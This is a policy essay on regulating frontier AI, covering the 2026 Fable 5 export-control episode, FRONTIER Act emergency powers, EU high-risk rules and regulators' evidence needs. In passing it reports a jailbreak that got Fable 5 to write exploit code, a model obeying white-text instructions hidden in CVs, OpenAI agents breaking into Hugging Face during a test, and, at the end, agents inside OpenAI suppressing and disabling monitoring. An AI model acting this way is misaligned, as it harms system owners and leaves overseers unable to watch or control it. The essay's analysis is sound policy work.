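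The concern was a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and gave users nothing they couldn't get from other public models. Alex Stamos, a security researcher who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's work, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.

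Anthropic and its partners had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the US government had taken part. This voluntary testing evidently did not guarantee that officials would tolerate the release afterwards.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the restriction on Mythos 5. For a few days, some customers could therefore use the version with fewer safeguards while the safer one remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

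### Whether access to a model is an export

The department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. This one named two models and set no general trigger.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when goods or technology might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second ground is a poor fit for the letter because the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

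Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Anthropic exports anything at all when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer. The user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, and in 2016 the department wrote that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government could answer that distillation lets users extract much of a model's ability through its replies. But the export rules for foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By that standard, the possibility of distillation is not enough to make access to a model an export.

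Three of the department's own advisory opinions, cited by Mayer Brown, also count against its position. The opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework at least plausible. Model weights are the clearest example of controllable technology, but they never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign staff. Some of the model's answers might also count as technology if they contained information necessary for using controlled hacking tools, but that would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block them, which was in dispute.

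Even if the courts accepted the theory, export law would be a poor basis for controlling releases. It restricts foreigners, but the danger came from anyone who wanted to attack a computer. The shutdown was global only because Anthropic could not verify nationality. If it had been able to, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to every American, including criminals.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. The government lifted the controls a week later.

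### Approval customer by customer

On 24 June, before Anthropic's dispute was over, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company's next model to go first to a short list of partners. He said the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request grew out of talks with two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy.

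On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 customers access to a limited preview of GPT-5.6, a family of three models of which Sol is the most capable. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It had agreed to the limited preview because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks.

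General release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. Quartz (2026) reports that CAISI evaluated the model, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and the administration then approved a broad launch. Altman named the Commerce Secretary, the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director as participants and described a "collaborative back and forth".

This restriction had a weaker legal basis than the one on Anthropic. OpenAI described a request and cited no statute or formal order, so formally it could have refused. But it had just seen the government remove a competitor's two newest models from the market with one letter. Its compliance is therefore hard to call voluntary, and later developers will probably also doubt that such requests are optional.

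In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from both companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, adds that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, required government approval. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. The executive order provides for officials and developers to choose partners together, so the dispute is about who makes the final decision. Lutnick's statement that his department had worked to approve Fable 5 makes the White House's claim harder to accept.

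Representative Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had objected in June that appointees were choosing who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports her statement and the administration's reply that it was collaborating with the laboratories.

### A framework without published criteria

The framework was meant to replace these improvised arrangements. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, but on 3 August the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing that month. Semafor pointed out that companies that were not at the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether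 to opt in.

By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

At the end of that month, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a joint commitment with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. The commitment covers how companies supervise themselves and does not clarify the rules for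 approving a release.

Officials have a good reason to keep some of this secret. A published hacking test would help developers train models to pass it, or to score just below the threshold, and might show attackers which techniques worry the government. That is a reason to withhold the test questions, but the government could still publish how long a review lasts, who makes the decision, and what a developer can do if it disagrees, because none of that would help an attacker.

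### Emergency powers in proposed laws

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint would both let the government stop a dangerous model. Days before the June directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, provided there were protections against favouritism.

| Question | Commerce directive (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (bill) | ARI blueprint |
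|---|---|---|---|
| What must the government show? | Grounds under export law | An imminent catastrophic risk, in a written finding for a final order | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm |
| How long does it last? | Lifted after 18 days | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a new finding | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court for more |
| Who must start a challenge or review? | A customer sued | The developer | The government |
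| Does it cover internal use? | Only by foreign nationals | Yes | Yes |

Under the federal bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. The Secretary would have to state the basis for every order and the conditions for ending it, and end it once the developer met them. The Secretary would also have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, after which the developer could challenge it in federal court in Washington. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

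The jailbreak of Fable 5 is a useful test of the bill's wording. The bill's threshold for catastrophic risk is much the same as California's, and help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". The Secretary could not have made the finding on Anthropic's account, because weaker public models gave the same help, but might have been able to on Sacks's. The bill would have required the Secretary to take a position in writing and defend it, though it would not have settled which account was right.

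ARI's proposal moves the dispute into court much sooner. Only senior officials in offices named by statute could issue an order, which could require specific safeguards or recall a released model. If the June directive had been such an order, it would have lapsed on the afternoon of 15 June unless the government had asked a court to extend it. The order would have stayed in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period.

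Who has to go to court affects whether a judge reviews an order. A developer that needs the regulator's goodwill for its next release may prefer to negotiate, even over an order it considers unlawful. In June, a customer sued while Anthropic worked with officials on new safeguards. The federal bill would leave it to the developer to sue, so a mistaken provisional order could stay in force longer than the whole Fable 5 episode lasted without a judge seeing it. The disadvantage of ARI's version is that officials would have three days to prepare a case about a technical danger they might barely understand. They might hesitate to act, or file a weak petition and hope to strengthen it later.

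Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This seems to be a response to the events of June, but the Commerce Department could still use export law again by citing the diversion of technology to foreign intelligence services instead. Congress would have to specify whether remote access to a model is an export to close this gap.

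Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to a CyberScoop opinion piece that criticises the idea, the bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order frontier developers to build in the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Anthropic's experience suggests that the details of this ability matter, since the company could shut down two models within hours but could not do so for only some users.

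### Leverage over the developer

Control at release can change a developer's behaviour quickly. If a new model would earn $200 million a month, each day of delay would cost the developer about $6.7 million in lost or postponed sales. The developer would rather spend $5 million on a safeguard than argue about it for a week, so the regulator can get the safeguard without proving a violation or collecting a fine.

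Anthropic thought the Fable 5 finding was minor. In Anthropic's own tests, eight less capable models could all produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the technique Amazon described in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

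If those results are right, the directive secured rapid compliance with a demand that did little for public safety. An attacker who wanted that particular help could get it elsewhere, while Fable 5's legitimate users had a slightly worse product. The government might answer that the technique could have led to something worse, and that officials could not wait to find out. Either way, leverage speeds up compliance with an official's request whether or not the request is a good one.

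Developers can comply in advance only if they know roughly what officials will ask for. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are correct. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the standard, so governments would have reason to check whether it is too lenient. Even a lenient standard would give developers and officials the same criteria to use when they disagree about a jailbreak.

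Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead publish a control in an existing category for new technologies, describing the technical features that concern it. Every developer could then check its model against the same description. Under the June letter, a competitor could learn only that the government objected to two named models.

### Pressure on the evaluators

The same leverage puts pressure on the people who test the model. Every day they take costs the developer money, and its competitors may be about to launch, so the developer wants them to finish quickly. But the testers also have a reason to delay, because they will take much of the blame if they approve a model that later causes harm, while few people will notice the benefits lost to an unnecessary delay. Which pressure is stronger may depend more on politics than on the test results.

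Frequent releases add to the reviewers' workload. OpenAI says that Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, are lasting tiers that can advance on separate schedules. If it updated each of the three every two months, it would have 18 releases a year. If the government reviewed each release for 30 days, the reviews would total 540 days, so on average it would be reviewing one or two OpenAI models at any time. With five such developers, it would be conducting seven or eight reviews at once.

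ARI expects that the government can maintain deep expertise but doubts that it can keep up with the volume of examinations. Its blueprint would therefore allow accredited private bodies to take over some of them once enough competent bodies exist. The alternative is to examine fewer releases, which requires a good way to decide which ones matter.

Officials may also have interests of their own. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government shareholding. If the government owned part of OpenAI, the officials who decided when its competitors could launch would be working for one of its shareholders. By contrast, the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June directive. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. These facts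 don't prove that the directive was a punishment. But when the criteria are secret, a developer can't tell whether a better safeguard or a better relationship with the White House would get its model approved sooner, so it will probably work on both.

### What counts as a release

Release rules don't cover internal use, so a company could use a dangerous model in-house for a year without starting the executive order's 30-day period. A stricter review would give it more reason to do so. The June directive did affect internal use, but it barred only Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including some of the researchers who could have fixed the problem.

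A release is also hard to define. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with two sets of safeguards, and the government treated them differently. It therefore cleared a model together with a particular classifier on 30 June. Anthropic has said it will keep refining the classifier to block fewer harmless requests. If Anthropic relaxes the settings in August, the underlying model will be the same, but the product may be more dangerous than the one CAISI tested.

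Other settings cause the same difficulty. OpenAI launched Sol with a new maximum level of reasoning effort and an "ultra" mode, in which the model directs several subagents. A developer could add such a mode months after a review and considerably increase what users can do. State laws partly address this by requiring a new report when a model is substantially modified, but a change to the surrounding software may not modify the model at all.

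One solution would be to approve a range of configurations. The developer would state the weakest safeguards and most powerful settings it intended to offer, and evaluators would test that combination. Any later version within the range could be released without another review. This would reduce evaluators' workload and give developers a clear rule, but developers would have to predict what they might want to sell in six months. It also would not help when someone discovers a new jailbreak, because the product becomes more dangerous without the developer changing anything.

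The moment of release is easy to identify for open-weight models. Nobody can recall the weights afterward, so review before release is the government's only real opportunity to control them. Open-weight developers most need clear criteria, but the White House largely left them out of its August preview. Export law offers little help because it exempts software that is already widely available. A foreign developer that publishes its weights abroad does not need US approval.

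## Rules for products and uses

Whether product- and use-based rules cover an AI system depends on what the system is for. A government can use these rules to regulate what employers and hospitals at home do with a model, even if it can't stop a foreign developer from publishing the weights. The EU's rules for "high-risk" systems are the most detailed example, and American states have tried both broader and much narrower versions.

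### How the EU decides that a system is high-risk

The AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk because they are safety components of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that an outside body already has to check. It classes stand-alone systems as high-risk if their intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in fields such as education, employment, credit and policing.

The 2026 amendments, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software that serves only convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger someone. For example, a program that sends the nearest lift to shorten the queue would normally be excluded, but one that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would not.

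The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples of how Annex III applies. A tool that scores or ranks job applicants is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it. So is a system that chooses which social media users see a job advertisement, because it affects who learns about the vacancy. A program that only flags discriminatory wording in advertisements is not high-risk, and neither is one that helps candidates improve their own CVs.

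Other recruitment tools are exempt because they perform a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews or confirming that a lawyer belongs to the bar. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that an employer can't obtain this exemption just by adding a human reviewer. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system, and must register the system in an EU database.

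People will still disagree about the boundary. For example, the Commission exempts a tool that organises CVs into a searchable database, but if the same tool also lists the most relevant CVs first, it comes close to ranking them.

### From the technical file to monitoring after sale

In the earlier example, a software firm built an applicant-ranking tool on another company's model and sold it to a supermarket chain. The software firm is the tool's provider, so it has most of the duties. It must write a technical file that explains the tool's purpose, what data the firm used, how it built and tested the tool, and how people can oversee the tool. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

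The firm must then complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does this assessment itself. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), biometric systems are currently the only Annex III category that can require an outside assessor. AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's existing assessment procedure.

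Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the remaining steps, which include signing a declaration of conformity, adding the CE mark found on many European products, and registering the system. No official has to approve the ranking tool before it goes on sale, so the process is much closer to self-certification than to licensing, even though the tool is classed as "high-risk".

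After the sale, the provider must follow a monitoring plan, correct problems and report serious incidents. The plan is part of the technical file. The Commission must publish guidance on the plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

The supermarket chain is the deployer and has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that deployers must monitor the system, maintain the quality of their data, and suspend use if a risk appears. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people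 when they use such a system in decisions about them, as Taylor Wessing notes, and this covers job applicants, who aren't yet workers.

A deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. Repurposing matters most for general-purpose systems, because the customer largely decides what to use them for.

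### When the EU rules apply

The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The amendments moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The delay happened partly because companies didn't have the technical standards they needed. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

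Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mainly gave the EU more time. That seems a fair criticism of the new dates, but the amendments also changed some duties, including what suppliers must tell their customers.

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the recitals, selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. If the software firm first sells its ranking tool in November 2027, it could still sell the same tool in 2032 without a technical file. A competitor that launches an identical product in January 2028 would need to comply from the first day. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

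This exemption suits machines better than software built on someone else's model. If the developer replaces that model with a new version, the ranking tool may behave quite differently even though the software firm has changed nothing. It is unclear whether that would count as a significant design change. If it does, the firm could lose its exemption because of its supplier's decision.

### Broad and narrow rules in the United States

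Use-based rules can reach very broadly. Texas's HB 1709, which would have required risk management plans and impact assessments, defined a "decision" as anything with a material effect on a consumer's access to a service or opportunity, or on its terms. That would have included many small choices leading up to a final decision.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that posting a vacancy on social media could have counted, since an algorithm determines who sees it. Using a language model to help write the job description might have counted too. Their example is a small business, which the bill would have exempted, but a supermarket chain would have faced the same problem. Texas legislators seriously considered the bill until mid-March 2025, and at least a dozen states have had proposals with the same basic framework.

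Texas instead enacted HB 149, which prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The law doesn't require employers to write impact assessments. But a tool that unintentionally ranks women lower than men wouldn't violate it, and unintentional discrimination is probably more common.

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as enacted in May 2024, was narrower than HB 1709 in that it covered only AI that was a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A tool that only helped draft an advertisement would probably not have been covered. Deployers had to assess the system's impact, notify the people affected, explain unfavourable decisions, and offer an appeal to a human where feasible. As in the EU, the timetable proved too ambitious, and in August 2025 legislators postponed the original start date of February 2026.

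California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates one kind of product, the companion chatbot. The operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

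These duties are specific enough for a parent or a journalist to check some of them in an afternoon. The law covers chatbots that are *capable* of meeting a user's social needs, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. A general-purpose assistant could therefore qualify even if its developer advertises it only for office work. The FRONTIER Act would limit state rules on frontier development but still allow state rules on uses such as this.

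### Drafting the advertisement and ranking the applicants

Suppose the supermarket chain is hiring for a new store in Europe in 2028. A manager uses a general-purpose model to write the job advertisement. The software firm's tool, launched that year and running on the same model, ranks the 2,000 applicants.

Using a chatbot to draft the advertisement isn't among the Commission's high-risk examples. The chain doesn't need a technical file for this, but it must still obey ordinary discrimination law. An AI system that selects who sees the advertisement is high-risk. So is one that ranks the applicants, and the duties for that system fall on several companies.

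| Company | Main duties for the ranking tool | What it is best placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model for firms that build on it, and agree in writing what information and access the software firm will get | Training data, internal test results, known weaknesses, planned updates |
| Software firm (provider) | Technical file, conformity assessment, registration, monitoring after sale | Its instructions to the model, its scoring method, tests on sample CVs |
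| Supermarket chain (deployer) | Follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the tool, inform applicants | The job criteria, who applied, who got an interview, how often recruiters overruled the tool |

The software firm can learn a good deal without the developer's help. It can submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name, and repeat this a thousand times to see whether the scores differ. But it can't see whether the training data included biased hiring decisions, or what kinds of answers the developer rewarded in post-training. The developer may also know that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in a document, such as white text telling it to rank the candidate first. Only the developer knows that an update next month will change the model's behaviour and make the firm's tests out of date.

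The supermarket chain needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, but EU law tightly restricts the use of such data. The 2026 amendments let deployers of high-risk systems process it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they protect the data and delete it afterwards. This provision doesn't require deployers to look for bias, so the chain can choose not to use the data.

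If there is no software firm and the manager pastes all the CVs into a general-purpose chatbot, the allocation of duties changes and depends on what the chatbot's developer has said the product is for. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026. DLA Piper (2026) reads them as meaning that a broadly marketed system is presumed to have high-risk purposes unless its provider has clearly and consistently excluded them in all the relevant documents. A sentence in the terms of service that excludes recruitment may not be enough if the developer's website recommends the chatbot for it.

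If the developer hasn't excluded hiring as a use, it is the provider of a high-risk system and the supermarket chain is only a deployer. If the developer has clearly excluded hiring, the chain has repurposed the chatbot and becomes the provider, so it must produce the technical file itself. The developer would normally have to help by supplying documentation and access for testing, but not if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The chain would then have the main burden of proving compliance, despite having the least information about the system.

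This is harsh, perhaps deliberately, since the sensible response is to stop using that chatbot to rank applicants. But a manager in a hurry could start doing so without telling the company's lawyers, which would make the whole company a provider.

### The case for regulating uses

*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an IEEE Spectrum article from February 2026, argues for this approach. The best argument for it is that many harms are visible only in context. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for jobs at the supermarket, and the hiring tool shortlists 80 women and 120 men. The selection rates are 8% and 12%, a ratio of two-thirds. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign.

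The supermarket can calculate this from its own records, but the model's developer sees at most the requests sent by the software firm. Testing the model before release might not have revealed the gap either, because it could come from the supermarket's own instructions, such as a request to favour candidates with no breaks in employment.

An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that nobody can test an AI agent in advance with every tool it might use, because some of those tools don't exist yet. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use instead of a single certification. This is an argument against relying on review at release, but it doesn't settle whether the developer or the deployer should do the evaluating.

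Supporters also want to use the expertise of existing regulators. An employment regulator already knows how to investigate a hiring process, and a medical regulator knows how to judge a diagnostic test. Existing laws can also apply to new technology. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine and still governs how AI tools handle patient data. But HIPAA doesn't require anyone to check whether an AI system's diagnosis is correct, so old laws may cover only some of the new risks.

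Finally, rules about uses can leave harmless uses alone. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), argued that the creator of a general-purpose model cannot prevent every harmful use, just as the developer of a word processor cannot. If the law made creators liable anyway, only large companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to build such models. He wanted regulation to focus on areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

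The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups and would gain from lighter rules on developers, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but doesn't prescribe how to make hammers. The analogy works well for fraud, where a user is to blame. It is much less convincing for the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test, because no user wanted the break-in.

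### What use-based rules cost and what they miss

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based rules can be much more burdensome than rules for developers because they apply to so many more organisations. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* similarly argues that regulating by "use" often covers far more activity, even though it sounds friendlier to markets.

If, in a hypothetical case, one model supports 50 hiring tools and each tool has 400 customers, a law on hiring covers 20,000 employers. If each employer spends 30 hours a year on compliance, the total is 600,000 hours, roughly the working year of 350 people. A rule for the model's developer would have to be extremely demanding to take as much time. But much of the information the employers would check, such as who got an interview, could never come from the developer.

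Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect these costs to discourage companies from using AI. HB 1709 would have required deployers to answer technical questions that even expert researchers might not be able to answer. A cautious company would probably have sent every proposed use to senior management for approval. Citing the researcher Jeffrey Ding, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such centralisation is bad for a general-purpose technology, because most of the economic benefit comes from many people experimenting with it in their own work.

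This argument is plausible, but HB 1709 never took effect, so we don't know how many companies would have given up. It is also weaker against a list like the EU's, which leaves out advertisement drafting and exempts interview scheduling. How much a use-based law deters adoption probably depends on how carefully legislators define the uses.

Defining the regulated uses requires some foresight. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody could count all the end uses of a system like ChatGPT, and called regulating them one by one a "losing game of whac-a-mole". The European Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, at least within the fields already listed. But someone has to think of the use first, and by then companies will probably have started selling products for it.

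For catastrophic risk, the most important objection to regulating products and uses is that some dangers exist before anyone uses the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the user may be the victim. Asking a company for an impact assessment makes little sense if the advanced system it uses might blackmail or defraud it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities, making the model resistant to jailbreaks, and watching for illicit requests. Ball thinks that even well-designed use-based rules would be insufficient, but doesn't reject them.

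A rule about a finished product can change how a company trains the model. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers products designed for this, as well as any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical modification, if that system's provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals mention cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse as possible safeguards.

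That approach works because the prohibited output is specific and an investigator can test whether the system produces it. But a product rule can hardly require a seller to rule out a hidden tendency to deceive, because nobody can measure that reliably.

### Making developers pass information to their customers

When a law places duties on deployers but developers hold the information needed to comply, it can require developers to share that information. Colorado's 2024 law required developers to give deployers a summary of the types of training data, the system's known limitations, and how they had tested it for discrimination, so that deployers could complete their impact assessments.

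The EU already requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to firms that build on those models, and the 2026 amendments specify in more detail what the provider of a high-risk system should receive. The provider and its suppliers, including the supplier of the underlying model, must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. When a customer turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation and known failure modes, and allow targeted testing, unless it has ruled out such uses. Breaking these duties can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

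The possibility of a fine matters because the two sides rarely have equal bargaining power. A software firm with 20 employees can't normally persuade a developer with billions of dollars in revenue to answer questions about its training data. Under the amended Act, the firm can at least point out that the developer is breaking the law if it withholds information the firm needs. The developer may reply that the answers are trade secrets, and the two could argue for a long time about what is "necessary".

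Documents also contain only what the developer has found out, so a developer that has never tested its model on CVs has no results to hand over. Technical access is probably more useful than documents because it lets the software firm run its own tests.

The firm also needs to know when the model will change. A good contract might require the provider to give 60 days' notice of any update and keep the old version available during that time, so the firm can rerun its thousand paired CVs before switching. The Act doesn't set a notice period, so small firms will have to negotiate one.

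This remedy fits open-weight models poorly. The written-agreement rule exempts free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who has downloaded it, so it is hard to see how the developer could sign an agreement with each of them.

Information should also pass back to the developer. The supermarket is the first to learn that the tool shortlists too few women, and the software firm finds out through monitoring or a complaint. The developer may never hear about it, even though the same weakness could affect all 50 hiring tools built on its model.

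### The FDA's attempt to assess companies instead of products

Medical software posed problems for product regulation before general-purpose AI did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs one at a time and reviews many medical devices before sale. The riskiest devices need strong clinical evidence, while many moderate-risk devices need only be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use a separate route called De Novo. A significant change to a device can require another review, which is inconvenient for developers who want to update their software every few weeks.

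In 2017 the FDA started the Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, to see whether it could assess the company first and spend less time on each product. It chose nine participants: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

The FDA planned to assess each company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and whether it had a "proactive culture". A company that did well could sell its lower-risk software without prior review and get a faster review for riskier products. In return, it would monitor how its software performed in real use and share the data. The amount of review would still depend on the product's level of risk.

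The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded in its report that fast-changing medical software could benefit from a new approach to regulation, but that this would require new legislation. Under existing law, the agency had to test the idea through the De Novo route, and the participants had few suitable products. It couldn't make them provide information beyond what the law already required. It also couldn't reserve the benefits for companies it had appraised, because competitors can use any new device category the FDA creates through De Novo.

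Pre-Cert is therefore weak evidence for either side of the debate about regulating companies. It stopped mainly because the FDA lacked the legal authority, before anyone could learn whether companies with good appraisals make safer software. But it suggests that a regulator can't move from products to companies just by changing its procedures. Congress would have to give it the power to demand company-wide information and to treat certified firms differently.

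An appraisal can also go out of date. Pear Therapeutics filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, less than a year after the report. A company in that position might lay off much of its safety staff while its certificate was still valid, so a company-based system would need to keep checking companies after certifying them.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a more modest solution that keeps the product as the regulated unit. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review. For example, it could use images from new scanners to retrain a program that finds lung tumours, provided the program still detected at least 90% of tumours in a specified test.

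A plan that describes future updates works when the manufacturer controls the software and can predict how it will change. It is harder to write one for a medical product built on another company's general-purpose model, since the manufacturer can't describe an update that its supplier hasn't announced.

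## What regulators must know and how they enforce

The FDA's pilot stalled partly because the agency couldn't demand company-wide information. AI regulators need different records depending on whether a law regulates companies, models, releases or products, and they need staff who can understand those records. Finding out whether a firm has broken the rules is usually harder than working out which firms a law covers, especially when the evidence is on the firm's own computers.

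### Who holds the evidence

| Regulated unit | Facts that decide coverage | Facts that reveal a breach | Who holds them | What staff must be able to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Revenue, AI spending, ownership | Internal procedures, security records, logs of internal use | The developer, its affiliates and their accountants | Who controls whom, and whether practice matches the safety framework |
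| Model | Training compute, sometimes capabilities | Test results, safeguards, later changes | The developer, and partly its cloud supplier | Whether the compute count is complete and the tests were good enough |
| Release | Release plans, and the versions on offer | The release date, and whether the product matches what evaluators tested | The developer, then anyone who can use the model | Whether a test result justifies a delay |
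| Product or use | Intended purpose, and what customers do in practice | Outcomes, complaints, how often people overrule the system | The seller, the deployer and the people affected | The field itself, such as hiring or medicine, and some statistics |

Outside accountants already check the revenue of listed companies. AI spending is harder to check, because companies don't normally report it separately and have some choice about when to record a cost. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act deals with timing by counting amounts a developer has paid or incurred, however its accounts treat them. If a developer bought $900 million of chips for training and spread the cost evenly over six years, its accounts would show $450 million after three years, but the bill would count the full $900 million. An official would still have to judge whether the developer had fairly divided the salary of an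 engineer who works on both AI and other software.

To check whether a company followed its safety framework, an official needs internal messages, security records and logs of what the models did, because financial accounts can't show this. Even the logs may be incomplete. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents running inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Officials should therefore ask how a developer protects its logs before relying on them.

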